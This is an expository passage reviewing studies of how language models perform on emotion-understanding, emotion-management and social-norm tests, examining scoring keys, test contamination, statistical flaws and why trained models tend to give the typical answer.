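The correct answer to each STEU item follows a rule from Roseman's appraisal theory. In 36 of the 42 items, the test-taker reads a situation and picks the emotion. In the other six, the test-taker reads about an emotion, such as Quan's surprise during a conversation with his wife, and picks its likeliest cause. Mayer and colleagues object to relying on a single theory because not everyone accepts it and because even good theories fit the evidence imperfectly, so some answers will be scored wrongly. A study by Dalal and colleagues, described in *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* (2025), gives this objection some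 support. They had people rate the plausibility of one model's STEU answers that the key marked wrong, and some of these answers may have been reasonable readings of the situation.

A GEMOK-Blends story has at least 100 words and contains five kinds of cue: how the character sees the event, what she feels, what she wants to do, how she expresses herself and what happens in her body. In one story, Rachel is at a concert by her favourite band and feels like singing and dancing. Later her heart beats faster, and she closes her eyes and wishes the moment would last forever. The options include "happiness and pleasure", "joy and happiness" and "pleasure and interest". The key is based on patterns linking cues to emotions, which researchers derived partly from theory and partly from data. A test-taker who uses "joy" and "happiness" interchangeably, as many English speakers do, could understand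 how Rachel feels and still get the item wrong.

The regulation part of the GECo has 28 workplace scenes, and in each the test-taker picks two of four thoughts. Two use strategies that the underlying theory classes as adaptive, such as acceptance or putting things into perspective, and two use maladaptive ones, such as catastrophising or self-blame. Picking both adaptive thoughts earns a full point, and picking one earns half. In one scene, you finish an important project and your boss complains that you neglected everything else. Thinking about the client's praise counts as adaptive, while thinking that you should have been better organised counts as self-blame. Scores depend little on the details of the scene, because self-blame loses credit even if you did organise the work badly. A test-taker who recognised the categories could do well without reading the scenes.

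The management part has almost the opposite design. Each of its 20 scenes involves someone else's emotion, such as a colleague who has just lost his job and starts to cry ten minutes before your next meeting. The five options represent accommodating, collaborating, compromising, competing and avoiding, and a theory of conflict management specifies when each is best. Each is correct in exactly four scenes, so someone who always chose the same strategy, such as collaborating, would score only 20%.

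All these keys describe a generic person, which caused a problem when *The Personalization Trap* (2025) tested whether a model's answers change when it has a profile of the user. The researchers assumed that correct answers to the STEU and STEM shouldn't vary with the profile. This is reasonable for the STEU, since the feelings of a character such as Alfonso don't depend on who is asking about them. But the researchers had rewritten the STEM items as requests for advice about the user's own problems. Whether to leave an unfriendly job surely depends on whether you have savings, so advice that takes savings into account isn't necessarily a mistake.

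### Six models on five tests

Schlegel and colleagues tested ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, Copilot 365, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and January 2025. All six are now well behind the best models. Each model took every test ten times, in separate conversations. The human averages come from the studies that introduced the tests. The researchers later gave the tests to new groups of 90 to 97 people from the United States and Britain, using short forms of the STEM and STEU. The figures below are percentages of the maximum score, and the last column gives the expected score from random guessing.

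| Test | Average of six models | Lowest and highest model | People in original study | People in later study | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEM | 78 | 75–83 | 52 | 69 | 25 |
| STEU | 78 | 72–85 | 60 | 63 | 20 |
| GEMOK-Blends | 85 | 80–90 | 67 | 68 | 20 |
| GECo regulation | 86 | 78–92 | 56 | 54 | 50 |
| GECo management | 75 | 67–85 | 45 | 54 | 20 |

ChatGPT-o1 and DeepSeek V3 had the highest overall averages, at 84%, and Gemini had the lowest, at 76%. Every model beat the human average on every test, whichever human sample one uses. *Heartificial Intelligence* (2025) also found GPT-4o above the typical human level on the STEU, so the result doesn't depend on one laboratory's prompts.

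The statistical tests add less than they seem to. For the STEM, Schlegel and colleagues compared 112 students with the models and reported *t*(170) = 25.5. The 170 is 112 + 60 − 2, so the calculation treats 60 runs of six models as 60 independent test-takers. But ten runs of the same model are much more alike than ten people. DeepSeek's scores on the GEMOK-Blends had a standard deviation of 0.00 to two decimal places. Counting the runs separately makes the *p*-values far too small. It also enlarges the effect sizes somewhat, because the researchers divide by an average spread that includes the models' small spread. All six models beat people on all five tests, which is more convincing evidence than the *p*-values.

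The size of the models' lead is less certain. The original human samples were mostly students and university staff, some of whom took the tests before 2008. On the STEM, the students' standard deviation was only 7 percentage points. If every student had had a 52% chance on each of the 44 items, luck alone would have produced a standard deviation of √(0.52 × 0.48 / 44), or about 7.5 points, and real differences in ability should have made it larger. A possible explanation is that the original study gave partial credit using the expert weights that MacCann and Roberts published with the test, while Schlegel and colleagues marked the models' answers simply right or wrong. Choosing to talk to people on Surbhi's behalf would then have earned a student 0.83 points and a model a full point. In the later study, people averaged 69% on the short form, which reduces the models' lead from 26 points to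 9, though the items aren't all the same.

The models' lead on the regulation test has a different weakness. Someone who picks two thoughts at random gets both adaptive ones a sixth of the time and one of them two thirds of the time, for an average of 50%. People scored 56%, barely better than chance. The test asks them which thoughts *they would have*, and an honest person may well admit to brooding, even though most adults can probably see something wrong with catastrophising. Schlegel and colleagues describe the models' task as choosing the correct option. People may therefore have been answering a question about their habits, while the models answered one about what is advisable.

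The six models also agreed closely about which items were easy. Their intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, was .88 across 105 items. That item count is consistent with the short forms of the STEM and STEU, since the full versions would bring the total to 154. The close agreement means the six models' results are not six independent pieces of evidence. Several companies built the models, but they used overlapping text and similar training methods, so whatever led one model to the keyed answer probably led the others to it too.

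### Tests written by ChatGPT

Schlegel and colleagues then had ChatGPT-4 write a new version of each test, to see whether it could do more than choose among answers that somebody else had written. They first told it the right answers to the items it had missed, then asked for new scenarios, options and a key. Each of 467 people took one of the original tests and ChatGPT's version of it.

People chose ChatGPT's keyed answer on 93% of its STEM items, compared with 69% on the original test. They also scored higher on its version of the regulation test (65% against 54%), but lower on its versions of the GEMOK-Blends (47% against 68%) and the management test (49% against 54%). Scores on the two versions of the STEU were almost equal. Pooled across all five tests, scores were 63% on the new versions and 62% on the originals, which Schlegel and colleagues report as statistically equivalent difficulty.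 The pooled scores are this close because large or moderate differences on four of the tests cancel out.

The paper establishes equivalence between the new and original tests only for difficulty, and finds the new tests a little less diverse in content. *Can Large Language Models reason about emotions like humans?*, the researchers' summary for general readers, describes the tests more broadly as similar in difficulty, reliability and validity. Cronbach's alpha was .11 for the new STEU, against .41 for the original, so people who did well on some of the new test's items were hardly more likely to do well on the others. People's scores on the old and new versions of a test correlated at .46 on average, with correlations ranging from .27 for the GEMOK-Blends to .74 for regulation.

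Some items show why ChatGPT's versions could be easy. A new STEU scenario begins "Chris felt a wave of contentment as he gazed at the artwork", which nearly names the emotion the test-taker must infer. The new STEM includes ordinary problems with ordinary solutions, such as a woman's loneliness after a favourite colleague transfers, another's nerves about a presentation and a roommate who leaves dirty dishes around. ChatGPT has evidently learned what people consider sensible, since 93% of people agree with it about what to do, but an author who knew only typical problems and typical advice could have written the same test.

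The 47% on the GEMOK-Blends is harder to interpret. ChatGPT may have written difficult stories with the right answers, or easy stories with the wrong ones. The study had no second key for the new items, so a person's answer counted as correct if it matched ChatGPT's.

ChatGPT did not simply copy the original scenarios to make the new tests. The researchers had 434 people rate the similarity of 3,174 pairs of old and new scenarios on a seven-point scale. Only 12% of the new scenarios scored 5 or more for similarity to any original. The closest pairs usually shared a theme, such as fear of flying or a promotion that went to a colleague. ChatGPT could evidently write new examples of familiar situations, which takes more than memory of the test but perhaps little beyond a good sense of what usually happens.

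### Published items and published theories

A model can also match the key without predicting popular opinion, and recalling even some of the openly posted items could raise its score. If a model recalls the answers to a quarter of the items and gets 70% of the rest right by other means, it will score 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.70 = 0.775, or about 78%, which is the models' average on the STEU. We can rule out complete recall, because no model averaged above 85% on the STEU even though the test's answers are public.

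Keeping the items secret wouldn't solve the whole problem, because the theories are public too, and a model can apply them to a story it has never seen. Roseman's theory links kinds of event to relief, regret or surprise. The regulation test uses a published list of helpful and harmful ways of thinking, and the management test uses a published account of when to compete, compromise or give way. Language models have trained on a great deal of psychology, while most of the students who supplied the human averages probably hadn't read these theories.

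Applying a general rule to a new case is a kind of reasoning, and a therapist who knows the theory does the same, so it would be unfair to call this cheating. A high score on a theory-keyed test is evidence that a respondent knows what the theory predicts, but it is evidence of understanding people only to the extent that the theory is right about them. The model that had learned the theory best would misjudge a new case where the theory is wrong. The same concern applies to the MSCEIT 2, whose manuals summarise published research.

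Public test material is a problem in newer studies too. Ahmed, Mansoor and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Professionalism*, gave six models the official practice paper for a situational judgment test that the British health service uses to shortlist doctors for specialty training. The practice paper is published for candidates to study, so it is convenient for testing models but poorly suited to ruling out recall.

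### What the popular answer would earn

If the most popular answer is usually the keyed one, models could get their lead over people just by always choosing it. Suppose a test has 20 items. On 16 of them, 60% of people choose the keyed answer. On the other four, 40% choose the keyed answer and 45% choose the same wrong one. The average person scores (16 × 0.60 + 4 × 0.40) / 20 = 56%. A model that always chooses the most popular answer gets the first 16 right and the other four wrong, so it scores 80%.

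The real averages were 56% for people and 81% for the models. I chose the invented numbers to give similar averages, so the resemblance isn't evidence that the models gave popular answers. The example does show that a model could lead by about 25 points without any insight that the average person lacks. Giving popular answers wouldn't explain the lead if those answers were wrong more often. If the popular answer were right on only ten of twenty items, for instance, someone who always chose it would score only 50%.

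The item-by-item correlation of .46 between people's and models' success doesn't show whether the models choose popular answers or reason carefully. A model that reasoned carefully would also produce a positive correlation, because it would make more mistakes on complicated stories, as people do.

The size of the correlation doesn't help much either. If the models had got exactly the easiest 81% of items right, and the items' difficulty for people followed a normal curve, the correlation would have been about .69. The actual figure is .46, so the models weren't simply succeeding on the items people found easiest. But the same is true of the modal respondent. With five options, the keyed answer to one item can be the most popular with only 30% of responses, while the keyed answer to another comes second with 45%. The modal respondent would get the first item right and the second wrong, although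 more people got the second one right. Enough items like these could bring the correlation down to .46.

Better evidence would come from the wrong answers. It would require the share of people who chose each option on each item, along with the option each model chose. The most useful items are those where the popular answer isn't the keyed one. On these, a model that predicts popular answers will pick the popular wrong option, while a model that works out the case will more often pick the keyed answer. A model that picks an unpopular wrong option is using some other method or making mistakes of its own. A model that has learned the theory or the item will also pick the keyed answer, so these data could be evidence that a model isn't predicting popular answers without showing how it chooses instead.

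### A test with an unpublished key

Part of the missing evidence exists for another test. In *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments* (2024), Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues gave five chatbots a German situational judgment test about teamwork. The test describes 12 situations, and the test-taker picks the best and the worst of four actions in each. In one situation, you and a colleague are having a heated but factual argument about a shared task. You could suggest an uninvolved team member as mediator, put off the discussion, try to persuade your colleague to give way, or insist on your own solution.

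The key is based on the ratings of 109 team-development consultants, who had nearly 16 years' experience on average and judged how effective each action would be. The situations are public, but the test's developers share the key only on request, so the chatbots are unlikely to have seen it. A respondent earns a point for each correct choice and loses one for picking the best action as the worst or the worst as the best, so scores run from −24 to 24.

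The comparison group was 276 applicants for pilot training, mostly young men, who took the test as part of their selection and so had good reason to try. They averaged 14.2, with a standard deviation of 3.3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 19.4 over ten runs, Copilot 17.5 and the assistant from You.com 16.8. ChatGPT scored 14.5 and Gemini 13.9, neither significantly different from the applicants' average.

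Mittelstädt and colleagues report how many applicants got each of the 24 choices right, which is enough to estimate the score of a modal respondent, who always gives the applicants' most common answer. More than half the applicants picked the keyed answer on 21 of the choices, so the modal respondent gets those right. It could lose at most one point on the other three, because on two of them at least 83% of the applicants had correctly placed the opposite action at the other end of the scale, so that action can't have been the most common answer. A program that knew only the applicants' most common answers would therefore score at least 20, more than any of the five chatbots averaged.

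But the chatbots can't have been doing this consistently. In one situation, 59% of the applicants chose the keyed best action, and the chatbots missed it in all 50 runs. Claude got four choices wrong in every run, and on each of the four a majority of the applicants had chosen the keyed answer. On the three choices where fewer than a third of the applicants had chosen the keyed answer, Claude got two right in every run and the third in nine runs out of ten.

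This is the opposite of what one would expect from a respondent who gives the applicants' most popular answers. Claude may have been weighing up the situations and sometimes disagreeing with the consultants, or it may have been giving a typical answer from another source, such as management books, whose advice needn't match the instincts of young men who want to be pilots. The chatbots' ratings of all the actions correlated at .81 to .98 with one another and at .78 to .87 with the experts' ratings, so the chatbots shared a pattern of judgment that differed somewhat from the experts'. The comparison also uses only three or four choices, and repeated runs of Claude don't add new ones.

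People's and chatbots' success on the 24 choices correlated at .46, coincidentally the same figure as in Schlegel and colleagues' study. Here the chatbots also clearly departed from the majority, which is another reason not to take the correlation in Schlegel and colleagues' study as a sign that models follow the majority.

When the chatbots missed the keyed answer, they usually chose the option the experts had ranked next. They picked the keyed answer 70% of the time, the second-ranked option 19%, the third 10% and the least suitable 1%. The applicants' choices followed a similar pattern. But the wrong answers are ranked here by the experts' opinion, not by how many applicants chose them. A respondent with good but imperfect judgment would produce this pattern, and so would one who chose popular mistakes, if those were also the less serious ones.

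## Why a model trained on text tends to give the typical answer

On the teamwork test, Claude sometimes gave answers that few applicants had chosen, so models don't always give the popular answer. But how developers train a model and how its probabilities turn into an answer both give good reason to expect it to lean towards the popular one.

### From a spread of answers to the likeliest one

Suppose that people who write about a certain kind of event mention one emotion 50% of the time and three others 30, 15 and 5 percent of the time, the same shares as in the earlier example. If a model gives these emotions the probabilities *q*₁ to *q*₄, its average penalty during training on text is

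−(0.50 log *q*₁ + 0.30 log *q*₂ + 0.15 log *q*₃ + 0.05 log *q*₄)

The penalty is smallest, at 1.14 with natural logarithms, when the four probabilities equal the four shares. A model that gave 97% to the most common emotion and 1% to each of the others would have a penalty of 2.32, because half the time the writer chose an emotion to which the model gave only 1%. This training therefore teaches a model the whole spread of answers, not only the most common one.

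Proportion scoring rewards the overconfidence that training penalizes. A model whose answers follow the shares scores 0.365 points per item. The overconfident model scores 0.49, about a third more, although its penalty in training is twice as large.

The argument so far concerns single words. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* why it should also hold for whole answers, however the model phrases them. If a model is 70% confident in a set of answers but only 60% of them are right, it could lower its training penalty by making those answers a little less likely. They argue that training on text removes errors this easy to correct. They tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions. The *base models*, which have had no training beyond text, were reliably well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence,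 meaning that answers they gave 70% probability were right about 70% of the time.

Those questions had known answers, so the result only suggests that models also learn how people's opinions are divided. Training text differs from a survey, too. People probably write about disastrous dinners more often than uneventful ones, and novelists and forum users differ from the students who supplied many of the scoring keys.

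A model that has learned the spread of answers still has to produce one. The temperature, *T*, controls how random that choice is. Each probability is raised to the power 1/*T*, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. At temperature 1, the model picks answers in the proportions it learned. Lower temperatures favour the most likely answer, and at 0 the model always gives it.

| Temperature | Chance of each answer (%) | Expected points per item |
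|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50, 30, 15, 5 | 0.365 |
| 0.5 | 68, 25, 6, 1 | 0.43 |
| 0.1 | 99.4, 0.6, 0, 0 | 0.499 |
| 0 | 100, 0, 0, 0 | 0.50 |

The model's knowledge is the same in every row. On the earlier 40-item test, with a correlation of .10 between items, this model would do as well as the average person at temperature 1, better than about 88% of people at 0.5, and better than about 99% at 0. Wang and colleagues' usual setting, 0.1, is practically the same as always choosing the most likely answer.

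People have no such setting. Someone who answers honestly gives her own opinion, and if she is among the 15%, she earns 0.15 points even when she knows what most people would say.

### How later training narrows the spread

After training a model on text, developers train it on people's ratings of its replies, and raters seem to favour familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this *typicality bias*. They took 6,874 pairs from a public dataset, each made up of two replies to the same prompt that raters had scored as equally correct. The reply to which a base model assigned the higher probability tended to be rated more helpful. The estimated weight on typicality, α, was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. The familiar replies may also have been clearer, in which case the raters had a good reason to prefer them.

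Under a standard method of preference training, the ideal result is

new probability ∝ (old probability)^γ × e^(*u*/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

*u* is an answer's actual usefulness, and β is how strongly the training discourages departures from the original model. If all the answers are equally useful, only the first factor matters, and it has the same effect as a temperature of 1/γ. When α equals β, γ is 2, and the model in the example scores 0.43 points per item even at temperature 1. Also lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the score to 0.47.

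But the answers to a test item usually differ in usefulness, and the second factor can then favour an unpopular one. Suppose that the answer given by 15% of people is right. It becomes more likely than the answer given by 50% only if its advantage in usefulness exceeds γβ × log(0.50/0.15). This threshold is 1.2β without typicality bias and 2.4β when γ is 2. A model can still learn an unusual right answer despite typicality bias, but in this example raters would have to prefer that answer twice as strongly.

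The narrowing starts before developers use preference ratings, so those ratings can't be its whole cause. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) examined four open models after each stage of their later training. After the first stage, in which a model learns from example answers, fifty replies to the same open-ended request already read like paraphrases of one another. The researchers then ran a small version of that stage themselves and included a sentence comparing time to a sandwich. When they asked the resulting model for 100 metaphors about time, 48 compared it to a river, although none of the examples had. The model took up the sandwich comparison only when they repeated the sentence five to seven times in the examples.

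Fortier and colleagues conclude that the preference for certain answers comes from the original training on text, and that later training reveals and strengthens it. In a preliminary analysis, they also found that how often a comparison appeared in the training text didn't by itself predict whether a model would settle on it. The answer a model tends to give is therefore not always the most common phrase in that text.

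The amount of narrowing depends on the training data. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), Karouzos, Tan and Aletras measured how much variety of meaning remained in the answers of Olmo 3, an open model, across 15 tasks. Two finished versions kept 34% and 38% of the base model's variety. Versions trained only on rewards for their results, without example answers or preference ratings, kept 93%. Part of the loss was an improvement, because wrong answers had disappeared. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models are more varied than the human data they should match, so narrowing isn't inevitable.

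A model that keeps giving one answer may still have learned the others. Zhang and colleagues found that models asked to name a US state repeatedly named a few, such as California and Texas. When the researchers asked Claude 4 Sonnet for states with their probabilities, the probabilities it gave were close to the states' frequencies in a large collection of training text.

Later training does more than narrow the spread of a model's answers. It sometimes also changes which answer is most likely, as Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) found in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They collected nearly 26 million responses by 208,021 people in psychological experiments and measured how well models predicted them. In almost every comparison, the base model did better than the version with later training. Extra decisiveness couldn't be the only reason, because it alone would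 have left the models picking the response people actually gave at least as often as before, and they picked it less often.

The average effects were small, at 0.07 to 0.14 standard deviations depending on the type of later training, but the gap for ordinary chat versions grew from 0.02 to 0.16 over four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models. It was largest in experiments on language and on reasoning. People make well-known mistakes in reasoning experiments, and developers train models to avoid these mistakes.

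The answer a finished model gives most often therefore depends on both what people usually write and what developers and raters reward. On an emotion test, the kind of answer they reward may be one that sounds wise or considerate. This could explain why chatbots' answers sometimes differed from those of the young applicants on the teamwork test.

### Predicting what Americans find appropriate

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models predict typical judgments. The study paired 37 behaviours, such as reading, flirting and belching, with 15 situations, such as a bus, a church and a job interview, to give 555 scenarios. By coincidence, there were also 555 raters, all in the United States. Each rated how appropriate the behaviour was in 50 of the scenarios, from 0 to 9.

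The researchers asked GPT-4.5 five times, at temperature 0.5, to estimate the average rating that Americans would give each scenario, and averaged its estimates. These averaged estimates explained 89% of the variation in the human averages and differed from them by 0.68 points on average, less than any of the 555 people did.

People could answer only in whole numbers, so the researchers also rounded the models' estimates. GPT-4.5 then beat 553 of the 555 people. Among models from later in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat 98.7% of people, GPT-5 beat 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 beat 96.0%.

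The table shows seven of GPT-4.5's ten largest misses and how the other models did on the same scenarios. A negative number means the model rated the behaviour as less appropriate than people did.

| Scenario | People's average | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waving to a friend in one's own room | 7.72 | −4.70 | +1.13 | +0.13 | +0.70 |
| Reading in church | 6.43 | −3.70 | +1.62 | −4.08 | −1.51 |
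| Running at a football game | 4.55 | +3.22 | +1.14 | +3.30 | +1.97 |
| Reading on a downtown sidewalk | 4.45 | +3.19 | +2.22 | −1.20 | +3.07 |
| Kissing at the movies | 4.57 | +2.84 | +2.96 | +2.18 | +1.54 |
| Mumbling at the movies | 4.00 | −2.73 | −2.08 | −2.75 | −2.96 |
| Reading in class | 7.89 | −2.60 | −0.19 | −5.74 | −4.86 |

Strimling and colleagues suggest that people who rated reading in church pictured hymns and scripture, while most of the models treated reading as a private activity that might disturb the service. Mumbling is generally frowned upon, but at the movies it is the politest way to say something to a friend. In both cases, relying on a word's usual associations instead of picturing the scene leads to the wrong answer. This explanation is plausible, but it was proposed after the results were known, and GPT-5 made neither the church mistake nor the one about reading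 in class.

One weakness of the comparison with people is that the models had to predict an average, while the people gave their own views. Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that when people rate how appropriate something is, they are reporting what their society accepts. Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician, argues in *LLM knowledge of social norms* (2025) that the comparison even favours people, because what people say defines the right answers.

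Scoring answers against the average rating favours people as a group, but not each individual. The averages had a typical standard error of 0.32 with about 40 ratings per scenario, which implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.32 × √40 = 2.0. If the ratings roughly follow a normal curve, an honest opinion typically lies about 1.6 points from the average. That is more than twice GPT-4.5's error, and even someone who knew every average exactly would be that far off if she gave her own view.

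The same research group dealt with this problem in a follow-up, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026), in which 320 people also estimated what Americans in general would say about the 555 scenarios. Six models still clearly outperformed the average person, so the difference in tasks doesn't account for the whole lead. People often gave extreme ratings, as if each behaviour were simply right or wrong, even though the researchers had asked for a population average, which is rarely extreme because people disagree.

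The follow-up also found that the models' errors were similar across runs of one model and across different models, so averaging several models helped little. People's errors were larger but varied more from person to person, so averaging people helped a lot, and mixtures of people and models did best.

The 2025 study suggests that averaging models helps little. The correlations between its four models' errors ranged from .29 to .60, with an average of .49. At that average correlation, combining four equally accurate models reduces the typical error by about a fifth, and combining any number reduces it by at most 30%. Averaging four people with unrelated errors would halve it. Perhaps .1 of the correlation comes from chance errors in the human averages, which affect every model's measured error in the same way. The rest is consistent with the overlap in the models' training text.

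Most social tests ask for the respondent's own answer rather than a prediction of other people's answers, but this distinction seems to affect models less than people. In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) gave 4,407 statements to 35 models and 50 of those statements to each of 2,046 people. For each statement, they asked whether the respondent agreed and whether most people would agree. The models almost always gave the same answer to both questions.

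This didn't make the models good at answering either question. Nguyen and colleagues gave each respondent a single score that combined how often they agreed with the majority and how often they predicted it correctly. Of the 35 models, 25 scored below the median person, and the best beat only 64.5% of people. Many of the models were old or small, and each person had a slight advantage because their own vote counted towards the majority. But the result shows that a model can rank high at predicting one kind of consensus without ranking high at predicting another.

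It may not carry over to other countries either. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared models with the ratings of 25,422 people, mostly students, in 90 societies. GPT-5, which had beaten at least 97.8% of Americans in the earlier study, beat 55% of respondents in the average society and only 5% in the society where it did worst. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, beating 82% on average. People were again giving their own views, so these figures make the models look better than they are.

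Within a society, the models ranked the scenarios well, with average correlations of .83 to .87. They were much worse at judging which societies were stricter about a given behaviour (.23 to .33), and they predicted differences between societies that were less than half the real size. When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States, and the fourth to its estimates for Australia. A model's typical answer is therefore more typical of some people than of others. Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, found a similar pattern within the United States, where eleven older models agreed best with younger and richer raters.

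### Predicting the consensus as a social skill

Predicting typical answers takes skill. One of the 555 scenarios is doing a jigsaw puzzle at a job interview, which few people can have written about. To predict how Americans would judge it, a language model has to combine what it has learned about puzzles, interviews and interviewers. Doing this well across many strange scenarios may require something that deserves to be called a model of situations and the people in them.

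How much understanding a model needs to predict the ratings depends on how predictable they are. A crude method would add a score for the behaviour to a score for the situation. Belching is rude almost everywhere, and almost any behaviour is acceptable in one's own room, so this method could work without understanding the particular scene. Strimling and colleagues don't report how much of the 89% it would explain. The scenes that test understanding are those where this sum gives the wrong rating, such as mumbling at the movies, and some of the models' worst errors were on such scenes.

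Getting along with other people also depends partly on knowing what they think. Nguyen and colleagues draw on a sociological tradition that defines common sense as shared belief plus the knowledge that others share it. On this view, a newcomer who reasons well about each case but can't tell what her colleagues take for granted lacks an important social ability. A consensus-scored test measures some of that ability in both models and people.

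People may work in much the same way. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) propose in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* that people decide how to act by completing a pattern, in effect asking what someone like them does in a situation like this. If they are right, predicting the typical response and reasoning socially differ less than they seem to. But this is a theory of human behaviour, and the success of language models isn't independent evidence for it, because the researchers based their model of people on language models.

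These arguments make it reasonable to count predicting the consensus as one part of social skill. Another part is knowing how a particular person differs from most people, as someone comforting a friend needs to. The cultural results give some reason to doubt that models are as good at this, since they predicted the general pattern well but departures from it badly. Those results concern societies, though, and may not hold for individuals.

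Models can also be wrong about what is typical. According to *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026), models predict more punishment and intervention in response to norm-breaking than people themselves report, and some greatly overestimate how often people would gossip about it. One possible reason is that a confrontation makes a better story than a decision to let something pass. A model could also predict every rating in these studies and still behave badly, because, as Häggström points out, knowing a norm is different from being inclined to follow it.

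### Models that write out their reasoning

Many newer models write out intermediate steps before they answer. This changes how the learned spread of answers affects the result, because the model gives an answer that fits the reasoning it has written. If the model mentions Alfonso's lost promotion, "sadness" becomes a likely answer. But the steps are also predicted text, so a model that begins with the usual thoughts about bad bosses will end with the usual answer.

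Reasoning loosens the link between a model's answers and the spread of answers it learned from text. Nakkiran and colleagues found that even base models lost their good calibration when they reasoned step by step. They think this happens because a model can't estimate how likely it is to reach a given answer before it has done the reasoning. In the experiments by Binz and colleagues, models with reasoning training were also worse than base models at predicting what people did.

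When Karouzos and colleagues made the reasoning version of Olmo 3 answer without its written steps, it became less accurate, especially on hard problems, but on almost every task its answers were no more varied. The range of its answers had already narrowed during training, and the written steps mainly helped it carry out its usual approach correctly.

The kind of training also seems to matter. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) examined how well models predict disagreement in people's judgments. Step-by-step reasoning improved the predictions of models trained on human preferences. Models trained to reason through rewards for checkable answers did worse. Such rewards suit mathematics, where only one answer is right, but they may teach a model to look for a single answer even when people disagree.

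So far, written reasoning has shown no clear advantage on the social tests themselves. In Schlegel and colleagues' study, ChatGPT-o1, which reasons before answering, tied for first place with DeepSeek V3, which doesn't. GPT-4.5, which also doesn't, came closer to Americans' average ratings than GPT-5 did, though GPT-5 was slightly better at ranking the scenarios. In the 90-society study, Claude Opus 4.6 without written reasoning beat a larger share of people than GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did with it.

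These models differ in many other ways, so the comparisons can't isolate the effect of reasoning. The comparisons also use tasks where the typical answer usually scores well, so reasoning can't raise scores much. Researchers could detect any advantage more easily by running the same model with and without written reasoning steps on items where one detail makes the usual answer wrong.

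## Experiments that separate the typical answer from reasoning about the case

We can tell whether a model gives typical answers or works out each case only by using items on which a detail makes the usual answer wrong. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model giving typical answers gets 10% of these items right and a model working out each case gets 80% right. If the two methods seemed equally likely beforehand, a model that gets four out of five right is about 900 times as likely to be working out each case as to be giving typical answers (0.8⁴ × 0.2 against 0.1⁴ × 0.9). A few well-chosen items can therefore be more informative than a long test.

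Altered items also need a control, because a model may have learned that test stories often contain a twist. The table shows how three kinds of respondent would answer the question about Alfonso, whose unpleasant supervisor is leaving.

| Added detail | Gives the usual answer | Works out the case | Expects a twist |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Relief | Relief | Relief |
| The supervisor had promised Alfonso a promotion that nobody else will honour | Relief | Sadness | Sadness |
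| The supervisor had promised a colleague a promotion | Relief | Relief | Sadness |

The stories must also be new, since a model that had already read the altered version and its answer would pass without reasoning about the case. Few experiments meet all these conditions, and most that come close test reasoning about beliefs rather than emotions.

### What people felt and what readers suppose

People who write about their own lives sometimes felt an emotion that most readers wouldn't guess. Tak and Gratch (2024), in *GPT-4 Emulates Average-Human Emotional Cognition from a Third-Person Perspective*, used such accounts to test whether GPT-4's judgments are closer to the writers' or to the readers'. The writer of each of 1,200 short descriptions of real events had named the emotion and rated 21 appraisals, such as how sudden the event was and who was responsible for it. Five readers had judged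 the same things from each description, and GPT-4 then did the same.

The table shows the average agreement across the 21 appraisals, calculated from the researchers' figures for each. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Comparison | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 with the average of the readers | .63 |
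| The average of the readers with the writer | .50 |
| GPT-4 with the writer | .46 |
| Individual readers with one another | .43 |

GPT-4's answers were closer to the average reader's than to the writer's on 20 of the 21 appraisals, and its emotion labels were also closer to the average reader's. Tak and Gratch conclude that GPT-4 has learned the viewpoint of a general observer.

GPT-4 could produce this pattern either by giving typical answers or by reasoning carefully about the case. GPT-4 and the readers had only a short text, while the writer also remembered what it left out. If GPT-4 and the readers shared only some insight into the writer's view, their agreement would have been roughly .46 × .50 = .23. It was actually .63, so they also misjudged the writer in similar ways. Shared stereotypes could explain this, but so could gaps in the text that no reader could have filled.

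Tak and Gratch also used 200 stories that psychologists had written to evoke one of 20 emotions. A statistical classifier identified the intended emotion 94.5% of the time from GPT-4's ratings of ten appraisals, compared with 45.8% from people's ratings. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 may be especially good at stereotypical stories. But GPT-4 rated each story eight times with little variation, so if ratings of the same story appeared in both the training and test data, the classifier could have recognised the story instead of the emotion.

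Models sometimes recover more of a writer's self-reported emotions than human readers do. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 123 Americans label the emotions in 729 of their own social media posts. Five models and six readers per post then tried to recover those labels. Averaged over the emotions, the models found 50% of those the writers had reported. Readers of the writer's own age group, gender and race found 29%, and other readers found 24%. But only 38% of the models' labels were right, the same as for the readers who resembled the writer. The models apparently found more because they named more emotions.

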